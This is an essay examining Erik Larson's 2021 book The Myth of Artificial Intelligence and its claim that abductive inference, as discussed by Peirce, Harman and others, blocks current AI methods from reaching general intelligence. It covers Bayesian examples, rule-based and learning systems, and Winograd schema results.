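# Erik Larson's Argument That Abductive Inference Blocks Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

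## The book and its argument in outline

The American computer scientist Erik J. Larson published *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence: Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do* with Harvard University Press in April 2021. The book is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Larson argues that such a machine would need abduction, the inference from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, and that no existing way of building AI can supply it. He concludes that there is no scientific basis for forecasts of humanlike AI or of superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

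### Larson and his target

Larson (born 1971, and not the journalist Erik Larson who wrote *The Devil in the White City*) received a PhD in philosophy from the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, with a dissertation that also drew on computer science and linguistics. In the early 2000s he worked at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down what people know as facts and rules. He later started two companies with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Knexient processed publicly available documents, and Influence Networks, which he co-founded, ranked colleges and universities using data from the web. He had worked in both main traditions of AI, hand-written rules and learning from data, and he told Tech Monitor that the experience had convinced him "we were just missing something central". He is also a fellow of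 the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Writing on its news site, Mind Matters, Larson (2025) still describes AI as automation.

The book came out with an endorsement from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. The bookseller Akademika also lists one from Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. The Thiel Foundation later gave Larson a two-year grant to work on a second book.

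The myth Larson describes in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* is the belief that true AI is inevitable and that present research is already on the path to it. He grants at the outset that the possibility of true AI is "a scientific unknown". He names the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level machines by 2029, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as prominent promoters of the myth. In Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, an interview from after the summer of 2022, Larson recalled reading Kurzweil's date early in his career and thinking it might be right, since 30 years was a long time. By 2005 he had decided that human-level machines could not arrive within 20 years without a major breakthrough that nobody could foresee.

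The book has three parts. Going by the contents list in Open Library's record, the first, "The Simplified World", takes up about 80 pages. It is mostly history. Larson goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed conversation as the test of machine intelligence, and accuses him and his successors of an "intelligence error", which was to treat human intelligence as only problem-solving. The second part, "The Problem of Inference", contains the argument about abduction and runs to nearly 150 pages, about half the book. The shortest part, "The Future of the Myth", covers the harm he thinks this myth does to science, above all to neuroscience, where large sums have gone into simulating brains on supercomputers in the hope that theories will follow.

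Larson's argument barely involves consciousness. He told Mind Matters (2021) that he had deliberately left out the question of what a mind is, because he wanted an argument for computer scientists that the public could also follow. He described the book as an exposition of the three known types of inference: deduction, induction and abduction.

### The premises

Larson does not set his argument out in numbered steps, but it goes into them without much strain:

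1. General intelligence requires abduction.
2. Rule-based systems deduce, and machine-learning systems induce.
3. Neither deduction nor induction, nor the two together, yields abduction.
4. No one knows how to program abduction.
5. Therefore, present methods do not lead to AGI.

The requirement in the first line is broad. Larson finds abduction in scientific discovery and detective work, but also in following a story, catching sarcasm and holding a conversation, so a machine without it would fail at everyday language as well as at science. He claims that abduction is necessary for general intelligence, not that it is sufficient. The philosopher William Hasselberger, in his 2021 essay for The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, thinks computers lack much more than abduction, because understanding a conversation or a play requires caring about things, which computers do not do.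 If he is right, AGI is further off than Larson supposes, and Larson's conclusion is still correct. Viraj Kulkarni raises a more damaging objection in his review for The Wire Science, *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case*. He says Larson takes human intelligence to be the only kind and never defines intelligence. A machine that did the full range of human intellectual work without abduction would meet the definition of AGI and falsify the premise.

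The second line of argument classifies existing systems by the kind of inference they use. Rule-based programs use deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Engineers supply facts and rules, and the program derives what follows from them. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to further cases. In machine learning, programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples, instead of following rules that a person wrote for the task. Larson calls machine learning "just automated induction".

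Larson argues that deduction and induction cannot add up to abduction because the three have different logical forms. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an interview and review from September 2021, he says they are "formally distinct", so none reduces to another and no two combine to make the third. His next claim, that no one knows how to program abduction, is about the state of the field. Researchers had been writing programs they called abductive for decades, but Larson replies that those programs perform deduction or induction under another name.

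This conclusion alone does not establish what the book sets out to show. Even if present methods do not lead to AGI, someone could find a better method next year, and it could even be certain that someone will. Larson addresses this in the last chapter, *The End of Science?*, with a point he takes from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics: nobody can predict new ideas. If AGI needs a discovery, and discoveries do not arrive on schedule, then a predicted date such as 2029 has no basis. In his view, forecasters have the burden of explaining how present work will lead to human-level AI. Larson can therefore cast doubt on predicted dates by pointing out that nobody knows how to build AGI, but that fact is weak evidence that AGI is impossible.

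A review from the Independent Institute, which publishes *The Independent Review*, reduces the book's argument to three steps: a human-level mind must be able to perform abduction; nobody can yet write a program that does so; therefore, existing computers are not intelligent in the way that people are. This summary omits Larson's classification of existing systems and his claim that deduction and induction do not yield abduction, and without these steps the conclusion does not follow. Engineers program a training procedure, and most of what a machine-learning system can do results from the training, sometimes to the engineers' surprise. A computer might therefore perform abduction even though no one knows how to program it. Larson needs the omitted steps to rule out that possibility. He says that whatever training produces is induction and that induction is not abduction, so anyone testing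 his argument against a trained system has to examine those two claims.

The reviewer's conclusion also differs from Larson's. The reviewer's is about the computers of the time, and few people in 2021 would have disputed it. Kurzweil and others did dispute Larson's conclusion, which is about what AI's methods can lead to.

The reviewer has doubts about both remaining premises. The literature does not agree on what abduction is or how people use it, and Larson sometimes stretches the word to cover human intelligence in general, as when he writes that abduction "sits at the center of all intelligence". This risks making the first premise true by definition. If abduction means whatever makes people intelligent, then general intelligence requires it, but the claim that machines lack it no longer rests on logic. As for the second premise, the reviewer agrees that abduction is very hard to program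 but finds no solid argument in the book that programming it is impossible. The reviewer suggests that *Why Computers Don't Think the Way We Do* would have been a better subtitle.

### How much Larson claims

Readers often confuse three claims of very different strength: that the methods of 2021 could not produce abduction, that no mixture of deduction and induction ever will, and that no computer ever will. For example, the headline of *No AI Overlords?*, a Mind Matters article on the book, says there are things computers cannot do "by their very nature". The article supports this by quoting a review by the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, who says only that abduction "for now" lacks an adequate computational form.

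Larson certainly makes a claim about the state of the art in 2021. In the last chapter he writes that "no one has the slightest clue how to build an artificial general intelligence", and that the type of inference it needs is "currently not programmable". The word "currently" limits that statement to the methods of 2021. Those methods included large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The best known was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They did not include reasoning models, which reached the public in 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mainly by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers), to work through a problem at length before answering. Larson's claim about 2021 therefore does not settle what reasoning models can do.

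Larson claims just as firmly, and without any time limit, that mixing deduction and induction cannot produce abduction. In the same chapter, he writes that induction is "provably distinct from abduction", so there is no bridge from one to the other. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that TechTalks quotes, he calls attempts to combine deductive and inductive strategies "always doomed to fail" in open-ended situations that call for knowledge of the world. In his view, more data and faster chips would make no difference. He still sees practical uses for such combinations. When he spoke to TechTalks, he was joining language models like GPT-3 to knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) to improve search and question answering. He expected this work to lead to better products but not to abduction.

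Of Larson's claims, the one that new machines can most directly refute is that a system limited to deduction and induction cannot perform abduction. If such a system did perform abduction, the claim would be false, regardless of what anyone knew about programming. Larson could defend it only by saying that the system does something besides deduction and induction. But then he would have to give up the classification that supports his claim that machine learning is only induction, and with it his reason for calling the approach a dead end.

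Larson does not claim that no computer will ever perform abduction. He calls the possibility of true AI an unknown, and he told Farsight, "I don't mean to say that it's impossible." He added that since nature has developed general intelligence, people should eventually be able to do the same. He also named achievements that would impress him, including a legitimate test of language understanding, which he said would convince him that a machine was intelligent.

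His tone is not always so open. The subtitle uses the word "can't". In the last chapter he asks for a culture that values ideas because AI will need them, "if any path to artificial general intelligence is possible at all", which allows that there may be no such path. Mind Matters (2021) reported a talk in which he called the quest for AGI "doomed to failure", though with the condition "absent a fundamental innovation". The Independent Institute's reviewer left a conference with the impression that Larson had become more convinced that the whole enterprise was futile. He may well be more pessimistic than his argument requires. But when he states a position on whether AGI is possible, he leaves the question open, and his premises would not support a stronger conclusion.

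The claim that computers will probably never perform abductive inference is Dembski's, who wrote several pieces on the book in April 2021. His review for Mind Matters, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), accurately reports that Larson does not argue that AGI is impossible, only that there are no grounds for thinking it must come. In another article for the site, *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021), Dembski gives his own view that computers "cannot, and most likely will never" perform them. His reason is underdetermination, the fact that any body of evidence fits indefinitely many explanations. If documents vanish from a safety deposit box, a corrupt bank official may have taken them, or a relative, or space aliens, or the owner, who has since lost his memory. More evidence eliminates some of these hypotheses but invites others, so the list is never complete.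 Dembski argues that one must therefore first see which hypotheses are relevant, and that nobody has any idea how to program a computer to do this.

Dembski supports the point with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem of mathematical logic, which he takes to show that any consistent set of statements has infinitely many models. But a model in this sense is a structure in which the statements are true, and it need not explain anything. A larger problem is that people face underdetermination too and still manage to find explanations, so underdetermination cannot by itself show that computers will not. Dembski's remaining point is that nobody knows how to program relevance. This repeats Larson's premise about the current state of the field, and it does not show, for either of them, that computers will never succeed.

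Two years later, in *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence*, Dembski (2023) gave up his view that abduction was "forever beyond the reach" of AI. He had found Larson's case seemingly "ironclad", but he changed his mind after asking ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to make sense of an odd story without giving it any candidate explanations. The answer impressed him, but this is thin evidence about what language models can do in general, because he tried only one story and the program needed a one-word hint to reach the explanation he had in mind. His change of mind doesn't contradict Larson on whether AI could ever perform abduction, since Larson had left that question open. The result does challenge Larson's claim that no mixture of deduction and induction yields abduction, because by his classification a product of machine learning, such as a language model, should not have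 come even close to the explanation.

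## Deduction, induction and abduction

Whether a language model has performed abduction depends on what the word means. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined it and changed his account of it several times over his career. Most philosophers now use the word in a different sense from his. Some of Larson's examples fit Peirce's sense and others the modern one, and his argument is much stronger when he keeps to Peirce's.

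### Peirce's bag of beans

In 1878 Peirce explained three forms of inference with a bag of beans. All three use the same statements: a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). The forms differ in which statement the reasoner infers from the other two.

| Form | Starts from | Infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result: these beans are white |
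| Induction | Case and result | Rule: all the beans from this bag are white |
| Hypothesis (later "abduction") | Rule and result | Case: these beans are from this bag |

In the deduction, the beans must be white if the premises are true. In the induction, someone draws a handful from the bag, finds only white beans and concludes that the rest are white too, though the bag could still contain a black one. To illustrate abduction, Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags of beans and finding a handful of white beans on the table. He finds that one of the bags holds only white beans, so he guesses that the handful came from that bag. He might be wrong, since someone could have brought the beans in from another room.

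Induction and hypothesis both go beyond their premises, but Peirce thought they did so in different ways. Induction concludes that unexamined cases are like the examined ones. A hypothesis concludes that there is a fact of a different kind, often one that nobody could observe. For example, someone who finds fossil fish far inland supposes that the sea once covered the land, though he can never observe that sea. Peirce considered hypothesis the weaker and riskier inference. He thought the distinction was clear in most cases, but he wrote that an induction that goes far beyond the observations gradually turns into a hypothesis, and that most theories in physics mix the two. This is hard to reconcile with Larson's claim that there is no bridge between the two kinds of inference.

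In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven distinguishes induction, which relies only on observed frequencies, from abduction, which also relies on what would explain them. Suppose someone has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour. He uses induction if he concludes from the count alone that all elephants are grey, and abduction if he concludes it because it would best explain the count. Larson classifies machine learning as induction because it works from data, but on Douven's account both kinds of inference can draw the same conclusion from the same data, so working from data is not enough to make an inference inductive.

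### From a form of argument to a stage of inquiry

From about the 1890s, Peirce gave abduction a different job. Inquiry now began with a failed expectation. Abduction proposed a hypothesis to explain the surprise, deduction worked out what else would be true if the hypothesis were, and induction checked those predictions. In this period he called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", a line that Douven quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce also gave it a new schema:

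1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Deducing "A" from "if A, then C" and "C" is invalid, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained. Peirce avoids the fallacy by concluding only that there is reason to suspect A, so other explanations remain possible.

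A suspicion can still be useful. *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the body makes urea. Krebs was surprised to find that the amino acid ornithine increased urea production. He suspected that it played a central part in a cycle of reactions, and he reorganised his research around that idea before he had a clear hypothesis about the mechanism. The philosophers Dov Gabbay and John Woods call abduction "ignorance-preserving" because the investigator still does not know whether the hypothesis is true, even though he has a reasoned basis for deciding what to do next.

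In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out a gap in the schema. The new idea, A, already appears in the second line, so anyone using the schema must have thought of A beforehand and cannot have got it from the schema. Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead be a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact and all of them would pass. Douven replies that accounting for a fact is not the same as explaining it, so perhaps only a handful would pass. The schema may therefore work as a filter, but it still doesn't explain where hypotheses come from. According to Sood and colleagues, the more elaborate schema that Gabbay and Woods later proposed has the same gap.

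Larson is therefore right that a theory is missing. Logicians have never written down a procedure for coming up with explanations, so programmers have had none to implement. But his claim that the three types of inference are formally distinct best fits Peirce's bean example, where each type arranges rule, case and result differently, and that version of abduction is easy to program. A computer can search a stock of rules for one whose result matches the observation and propose the corresponding case, as logic programs for abduction do. Nobody knows how to write down the step that introduces a new idea, and Peirce's later schema gives no form for it. The difference in form therefore does not explain why abduction is hard to program.

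### Inference to the best explanation

The modern meaning of abduction comes largely from a 1965 paper by the philosopher Gilbert Harman. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a 2026 survey of abduction in language models by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, describes his view that one may infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis. Harman called this inference to the best explanation. He said that judging which explanation is best would depend on such things as simplicity, plausibility and how much the hypothesis explains, but he declined to say exactly how.

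The discovery of Neptune shows how the inference works. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was deviating from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. One possible explanation was that the theory was false, but it had succeeded so often that this seemed a poor explanation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unknown eighth planet was disturbing the orbit, and astronomers soon found the planet. Peirce's later account is about how Adams and Leverrier came to think of the planet, while Harman's is about why they were entitled to prefer that explanation to the idea that Newton's theory was false.

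New information can undermine an abductive conclusion, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. Douven gives the example of someone who sees two friends jogging together after they had fallen out badly. The best explanation seems to be that the friends have made up. If they turn out to be former business partners with money matters to settle, that explanation is no longer clearly the best.

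Harman regarded induction as a special type of inference to the best explanation. On his view, someone who infers from sightings that all elephants are grey always relies, at least implicitly, on what would explain those sightings. Peirce treated abduction as separate from induction. Tomis Kapitan, in an entry for The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), explains that Peirce thought abduction had its own standard of correctness, which could not be reduced to deductive validity or inductive strength, but Kapitan is not sure that Peirce ever gave a convincing argument for this. If Harman is right, it does not follow that machine learning can perform every kind of abduction, since a system might manage only the inductive kind. But Larson goes too far in calling the types of inference "provably distinct", since no one has proved this of induction and abduction, and philosophers still dispute the boundary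 between them.

Peter Lipton recombined the two steps in his book on the subject (1991, second edition 2004). The reasoner first produces a limited set of plausible candidates and then accepts the one that would explain the evidence best. The second step can find the true explanation only if the first has produced it, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen based an objection on this in 1989. He argued that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot", and that there is no reason to suppose the true explanation is usually among those people consider. One of Peirce's early examples has this weakness. After landing at a port in a Turkish province, he saw a man on horseback under a canopy held by four horsemen, and he inferred that this was the governor because he could think of nobody else who would receive such an honour.

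Philosophers have tried several repairs. One is to add "none of the above" to the list of candidate explanations, which guarantees that something on it is true. But "none of the above" makes no specific predictions, so it can hardly compete as an explanation. Lipton and Alan Musgrave would accept the best candidate only if it is also good enough, but nobody has a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. None of these proposals helps anyone think of an explanation that is missing from the list.

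### Which part Larson means

In abduction, hypothesis generation produces candidate explanations, and hypothesis selection picks the most plausible one. The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls these the fill-up and cut-down problems. Computer scientists use the term "abduction" at least as inconsistently as philosophers do. Salimi and colleagues found that some researchers use it when a program chooses from a list of explanations, while others use it when a program writes an explanation from scratch. Sood and colleagues count both creating and selecting a possible hypothesis as abduction, but reserve "inference to the best explanation" for a longer process that also tests hypotheses by deduction and induction.

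Larson moves between the two parts without saying so. He means generation when he tells TechTalks that the failure of hand-written rules should have led researchers towards "abduction or hypothesis generation". He must also mean generation when he dismisses Bayesian networks as "abduction in name only", because the dismissal would be wrong if selection were enough for abduction. These networks do select, since they compute how probable various causes are and rank the ones their builders have put into them.

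Many of Larson's examples from language only require choosing among known interpretations. *The limits of logic* (The Critic, 2022) mentions one of them, the sentence "the box is in the pen". A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for animals, and any dictionary lists both meanings. A reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens can choose between these meanings without inventing a third.

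Larson's own definition in the book is harder to classify. He writes that people guess which hypotheses seem plausible "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities". This sounds like selection, but nobody can score infinitely many hypotheses, so something must first reduce them to a few worth considering. Dembski, in Mind Matters, calls this narrowing a judgment of relevance and credits Larson with the point. In his example of the missing documents, people seldom have to reject the local zoo keeper as a suspect, because he never occurs to them. In practice, then, choosing from an unlimited range amounts to generating a short list. A program that chooses well from a list somebody else wrote would count against Larson's claims about ambiguous sentences, but not against his claims about discovery.

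### The wet street in numbers

The TechTalks reviewer illustrates abduction with a wet street. Someone steps outside, sees that the street is wet and thinks of rain. But the sun is shining and the pavement is dry. Then he notices a street-washing tanker parked down the road and concludes that the tanker wet the street.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, can express the choice between rain and the tanker. Each hypothesis needs a prior, which is how probable it was before the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The evidence here is a wet street with a dry pavement beside it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

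| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Tanker | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses after the evidence are the ratio of the products in the last column, 0.018 to 0.0003, or 60 to 1 in favour of the tanker. Rain was 15 times as probable as the tanker before the evidence, but the evidence favours the tanker by 900 to 1 because rain almost never leaves the pavement dry.

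The rule scored two hypotheses but did not generate either one, which is the gap Larson stresses. In the story, the tanker is parked in plain view, so a person looking down the street would see it and get the idea. If the tanker were out of sight, the person would have to think of it unprompted.

Leaving out a hypothesis can also ruin the result. If rain and the tanker are the only possibilities, the tanker's probability is about 98 per cent. Suppose there has been a hard frost, and a burst water main has a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 0.9. The product is 0.045, and including it lowers the tanker's probability to about 28 per cent. The tanker is still 60 times as probable as rain, but it is probably not what happened, and no one could have told from the original calculation that the water main was missing.

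Someone also has to decide what counts as evidence. If the observer had recorded only that the street was wet and ignored the pavement, rain would have explained the evidence about as well as the tanker, and its higher prior would have made it about 15 times as probable. In a small, closed field, such as the faults of a particular machine, engineers can list the possible causes and relevant observations in advance, so the gap hardly matters. Larson is concerned with situations where nobody can write such a list.

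### Whether good explanations are just probable ones

In this calculation, the choice of the tanker depends only on a prior and a likelihood, not on explanation. Some philosophers think choosing the best explanation involves nothing more, while others think the quality of an explanation counts in its own right.

Van Fraassen argued that giving a hypothesis extra weight because it explains the evidence well is either redundant or irrational. If a rule that rewards good explanations gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, it adds nothing. If it gives different ones, a bookmaker can offer someone who follows the rule a series of bets that each seem fair to him but together guarantee him a loss. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that such a loss may be worth accepting if the rule has other benefits. Speed might be one of them, since Douven has argued that, in a world like ours, a rule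 of this kind can give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule does.

Lipton thought that the two approaches were compatible. Bayes' rule specifies how people should revise their priors but not where to get them, so he proposed that they use explanatory considerations to set priors and, where necessary, likelihoods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven finds this less helpful than it looks. A Bayesian who sees no connection between explanation and truth might give the best explanation an equally high prior for no reason at all without breaking any law of probability, so it is unclear what Lipton's advice would have him do differently. Samir Okasha and others have put forward a more modest version, in which explanatory quality is a rough guide for cases where people would otherwise have no idea what numbers to use.

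Experiments on how people reason give some support to both camps. Douven and Jonah Schupbach found that explanatory considerations lead people to make probability judgments that differ from what Bayes' rule prescribes. In a later analysis of those experiments, Douven found that participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. But Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations, so a preference for good explanations can also mislead.

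The dispute remains open, and either outcome would cause Larson some trouble if abduction meant selecting among hypotheses. He told TechTalks that Bayesian models "are variants of induction", so if selection is only Bayesian reasoning, then by his own classification induction can do that part of abduction. If selection is something more, the programmer needs a measure of explanatory quality, and philosophers have begun to propose such measures. Neither outcome would explain where the hypotheses come from. Stathis Psillos has suggested that abduction picks plausible candidates and Bayesian methods test them, which is close to what Peirce had in mind.

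### Peirce's puzzle about guessing

Larson calls his ninth chapter "The Puzzle of Peirce (and Peirce's Puzzle)". Peirce's puzzle was why people guess correctly far more often than chance would allow. In his essay *Guessing*, published posthumously in the magazine *Hound & Horn* in 1929, Peirce reckons that a sufficiently fanciful being could think of a million million hypotheses to explain any phenomenon. Anyone choosing among them at random would almost never find the right one. Yet Galileo and other great scientists reached true theories after only a few wrong guesses, and Peirce refused to believe that this was luck.

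Peirce told a story about his own guessing. He had left an expensive government watch in his cabin on a steamboat and came back to find it gone. He lined up about twenty waiters, chatted briefly with each and found no clue. Then he told himself he had to name someone anyway, and at once he felt certain which man was the thief. A Pinkerton detective suspected another waiter more and followed him. But when the watch turned up at a pawnshop, the pawnbroker's description fitted the man Peirce had picked.

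Peirce also had better evidence than an anecdote, from experiments he ran with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow at Johns Hopkins University. One of them pressed on the other's finger, changed the pressure by less than one per cent and then changed it back. The subject said how confident he was that he had felt a difference. Even when he felt none, he had to say whether the middle pressure was greater or less than the others. Peirce recalled that about three in five of these apparently random answers, which numbered nearly a thousand, were correct. Chance would have produced about half, and with so many answers a gap of that size is very unlikely to be an accident.

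Peirce offered two explanations. The first was that people pick up hints from observation without being aware of them, as the subject of the experiment evidently did and as Peirce thought he had done with the waiters. The second, which he called a surmise, was that the human mind developed under the influence of the laws of nature and so tends to think in patterns like nature's. He compared the human ability to guess to a bird's ability to fly and sing.

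The experiment is good evidence that people use hints they do not notice, but it does not show how they generate good hypotheses. The subject chose between two answers, greater or less, and Peirce chose his suspect from a row of waiters. Galileo had no such list to choose from. The claim that he needed only a few guesses is an impression drawn from histories of science, which tend to record the guesses that worked. Peirce's surmise about the mind could explain how people generate good hypotheses, but he had no test of it, and it would have to cover subjects such as atomic physics, which had no obvious bearing on our ancestors' survival.

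Peirce also allowed that few hypotheses are pure guesses. Someone trying to explain a stranger's odd behaviour has little to go on, but if he knows that the man is inclined to extravagant beliefs, he can deduce that some explanations are more promising and guess among those. Peirce therefore described such a hypothesis as partly deduction and partly guess. Observations the guesser made without noticing and a mind shaped by evolution would narrow the options further, and both come from past contact with the world. A machine that learns from data is also shaped by the world it learned from, so Larson needs a reason to think that this could not guide its guesses in the same way.

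## Why Larson says rules and learning from data fall short

Larson says learning from data falls short because it is induction, which he thinks can only extend past patterns. He argues separately against deduction, the approach AI researchers tried first.

### Rules and common knowledge

The founders of AI, including Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, expected intelligent thought to come from deductive rules. Larson told TechTalks that this "was never the case, really". Deduction derives what the premises already imply, and any large set of premises implies far more than a program could use.

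In The New Atlantis, Hasselberger uses his coffee mug to illustrate the problem of relevance. He knows that it holds coffee, that it weighs less than Saturn and that it took no part in the French Revolution. But when wind from the window ruffles his papers, the only fact that matters is that the mug would hold them down. A program could have this fact in its database and still fail to pick it out, because thousands of other facts about the mug are equally true. A programmer could add a rule about wind and loose papers, but the next situation would need another rule. Rules for choosing among those rules would have the same problem, because the program would still have to determine which ones applied.

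Deduction also gives a program no way to take back a conclusion. Suppose a program has the rule that a mug dropped from an upstairs window breaks. When someone drops a mug, the program concludes that it is broken. If the program then learns that the mug landed in deep snow, the conclusion still follows, because adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. The programmer can add snow to the rule as an exception, but there are others, such as a hedge, an awning or someone catching the mug. This objection applies to classical logic but not to every rule-based program, because AI researchers have devised several logics in which a conclusion holds by default and lapses when an exception turns up. The programmer still has to supply the defaults and exceptions, so there is just as much to write down.

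Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation whom Larson quotes, called the number of facts people know "in a certain very pregnant sense, infinite". In 1960 he dismissed the hope of giving a machine such knowledge as "utterly chimerical", in a passage that appears on the blog The Universe of Discourse (2026). The number alone is not decisive, because a few axioms of arithmetic imply infinitely many sums, and a program that knew when the mug was made could deduce that it did not exist during the French Revolution. Knowledge that people use without ever having put it into words is harder to deal with, because someone would have to formulate it before it could be typed in.

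Cyc, the project Larson worked on at Cycorp, was the most determined attempt to enter common knowledge by hand. Doug Lenat started it in 1984, and its staff spent decades on the work. The TechTalks reviewer describes this kind of work as an endless chase, in which programmers keep adding facts and rules and the system keeps making new mistakes. Terry Winograd had avoided the problem in SHRDLU, his program of about 1970, by limiting it to a world of toy blocks small enough for him to describe completely.

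Large language models acquire much of this knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as facts. The blogger at The Universe of Discourse agrees with Bar-Hillel that an accurate model of language needs an accurate model of the world, and says that machines now write text that fools sophisticated readers. Larson's case against rules does not apply to these models, so he needs a separate argument against them.

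### Learning from past cases

Larson describes machine learning as "the detection of regularity". It works well for spam filters because tomorrow's spam mostly resembles yesterday's, and for games because their rules never change, so moves that won before tend to win again. But "Manhattan isn't Atari or Go", he writes, and a system that relies on regularity will fail where the world is irregular.

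Larson's main example is rare events. Dembski (2021), in *Review of Erik Larson’s THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, quotes him on a self-driving car that rammed a passenger bus while avoiding a pylon. More data is a slow remedy. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, each of which happens on one trip in a million. A training set of a million trips would contain, on average, one example of each kind, but by chance it would miss about 37 per cent of the kinds. About one new trip in 270 would then involve a kind of event that was missing from the training set. This would matter less if the system had learned something general about obstacles, as human drivers have, but the number of recorded trips does not show whether it has.

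Larson's most general objection is that in machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data". He told TechTalks that this is "demonstrably not true" of many inferences people routinely make. If he means that the conclusion must occur in the data, he is wrong about machine learning. A spam filter classifies messages first sent after it was trained, and *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) lists summarising new texts among the abilities of language models. He may mean instead that the data must contain some pattern that leads to the conclusion. This is much more plausible, but it does not rule out abduction. Text written by people is full of puzzles followed by explanations, so it may contain patterns in how people explain things as well as patterns in the things they explain.

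Larson's example of Copernicus makes the objection look stronger. Astronomers had plenty of data that fitted Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth, and they had adjusted the system to account for most of the data that did not. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre when little evidence favoured doing so. A program that looked only for patterns in the planets' positions would have had little basis for making the same change. But Copernicus could draw on much more than those positions, and so can a system that has learned from a library. Some programs also generate their own data instead of relying on records of the past, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself.

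### A man buys groceries

Larson thinks ordinary language requires abduction as much as astronomy does. In chapter 14 he discusses the deductions, inductions and abductions involved in a mundane story about a man buying groceries. The Independent Institute's reviewer thought this was perhaps the best chapter in the book.

An invented story of the same type shows the role of each of the three kinds of inference. Sam fills a basket with flour, eggs and milk. At the till he pats his pockets, groans and asks the cashier to put the basket aside. He returns ten minutes later, out of breath.

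1. By deduction, the reader can conclude that the basket is not empty, since there are eggs in it. This is certain, and no help in following the story.
2. By induction, the reader expects Sam to pay, since people who take a full basket to a till nearly always do. He doesn't, so this expectation fails.
3. By abduction, the reader supposes that Sam has left his wallet at home. That would explain the patting, the groan, the abandoned basket and the shortness of breath, although the story never mentions a wallet.

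If Sam then pays with his phone, the reader easily gives up the guess that he had gone back for his wallet and decides that he had gone back for the phone. A program limited to classical deduction could not revise its conclusion this way.

The story shows that a reader must supply something missing from the text, but it is weaker evidence that induction could not supply it. Forgotten wallets are common in life and fiction, so a system trained on enough stories would connect a man patting his pockets at a till with a missing wallet. An example that separated abduction from well-informed induction would have to be one in which familiar associations gave no help.

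### Winograd schemas

Winograd schemas were meant to be examples of that kind. The original comes from Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. But fear of violence would give the council a reason to refuse a permit, whereas the demonstrators' fear would rarely be one, so "they" must mean the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes the demonstrators' views the reason for the refusal, so "they" then means the demonstrators. In each version, the reader chooses between two hypotheses by picking the one that better explains the refusal.

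The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to use such pairs as a test of machine intelligence. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the design was meant to stop programs from passing by simple tricks. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick such as always picking the nearest noun gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right only half the time. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word associations could settle. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" does not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. People score about 95 per cent on the schemas.

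Machines went from guessing to nearly that level in about three years. The scores below come from Kocijan and colleagues, except the 2018 score, which is from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, in the only contest ever held | 58% |
| 2018 | The standard 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | The first 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
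| November 2019 | The same 273 sentences | 90.1% |

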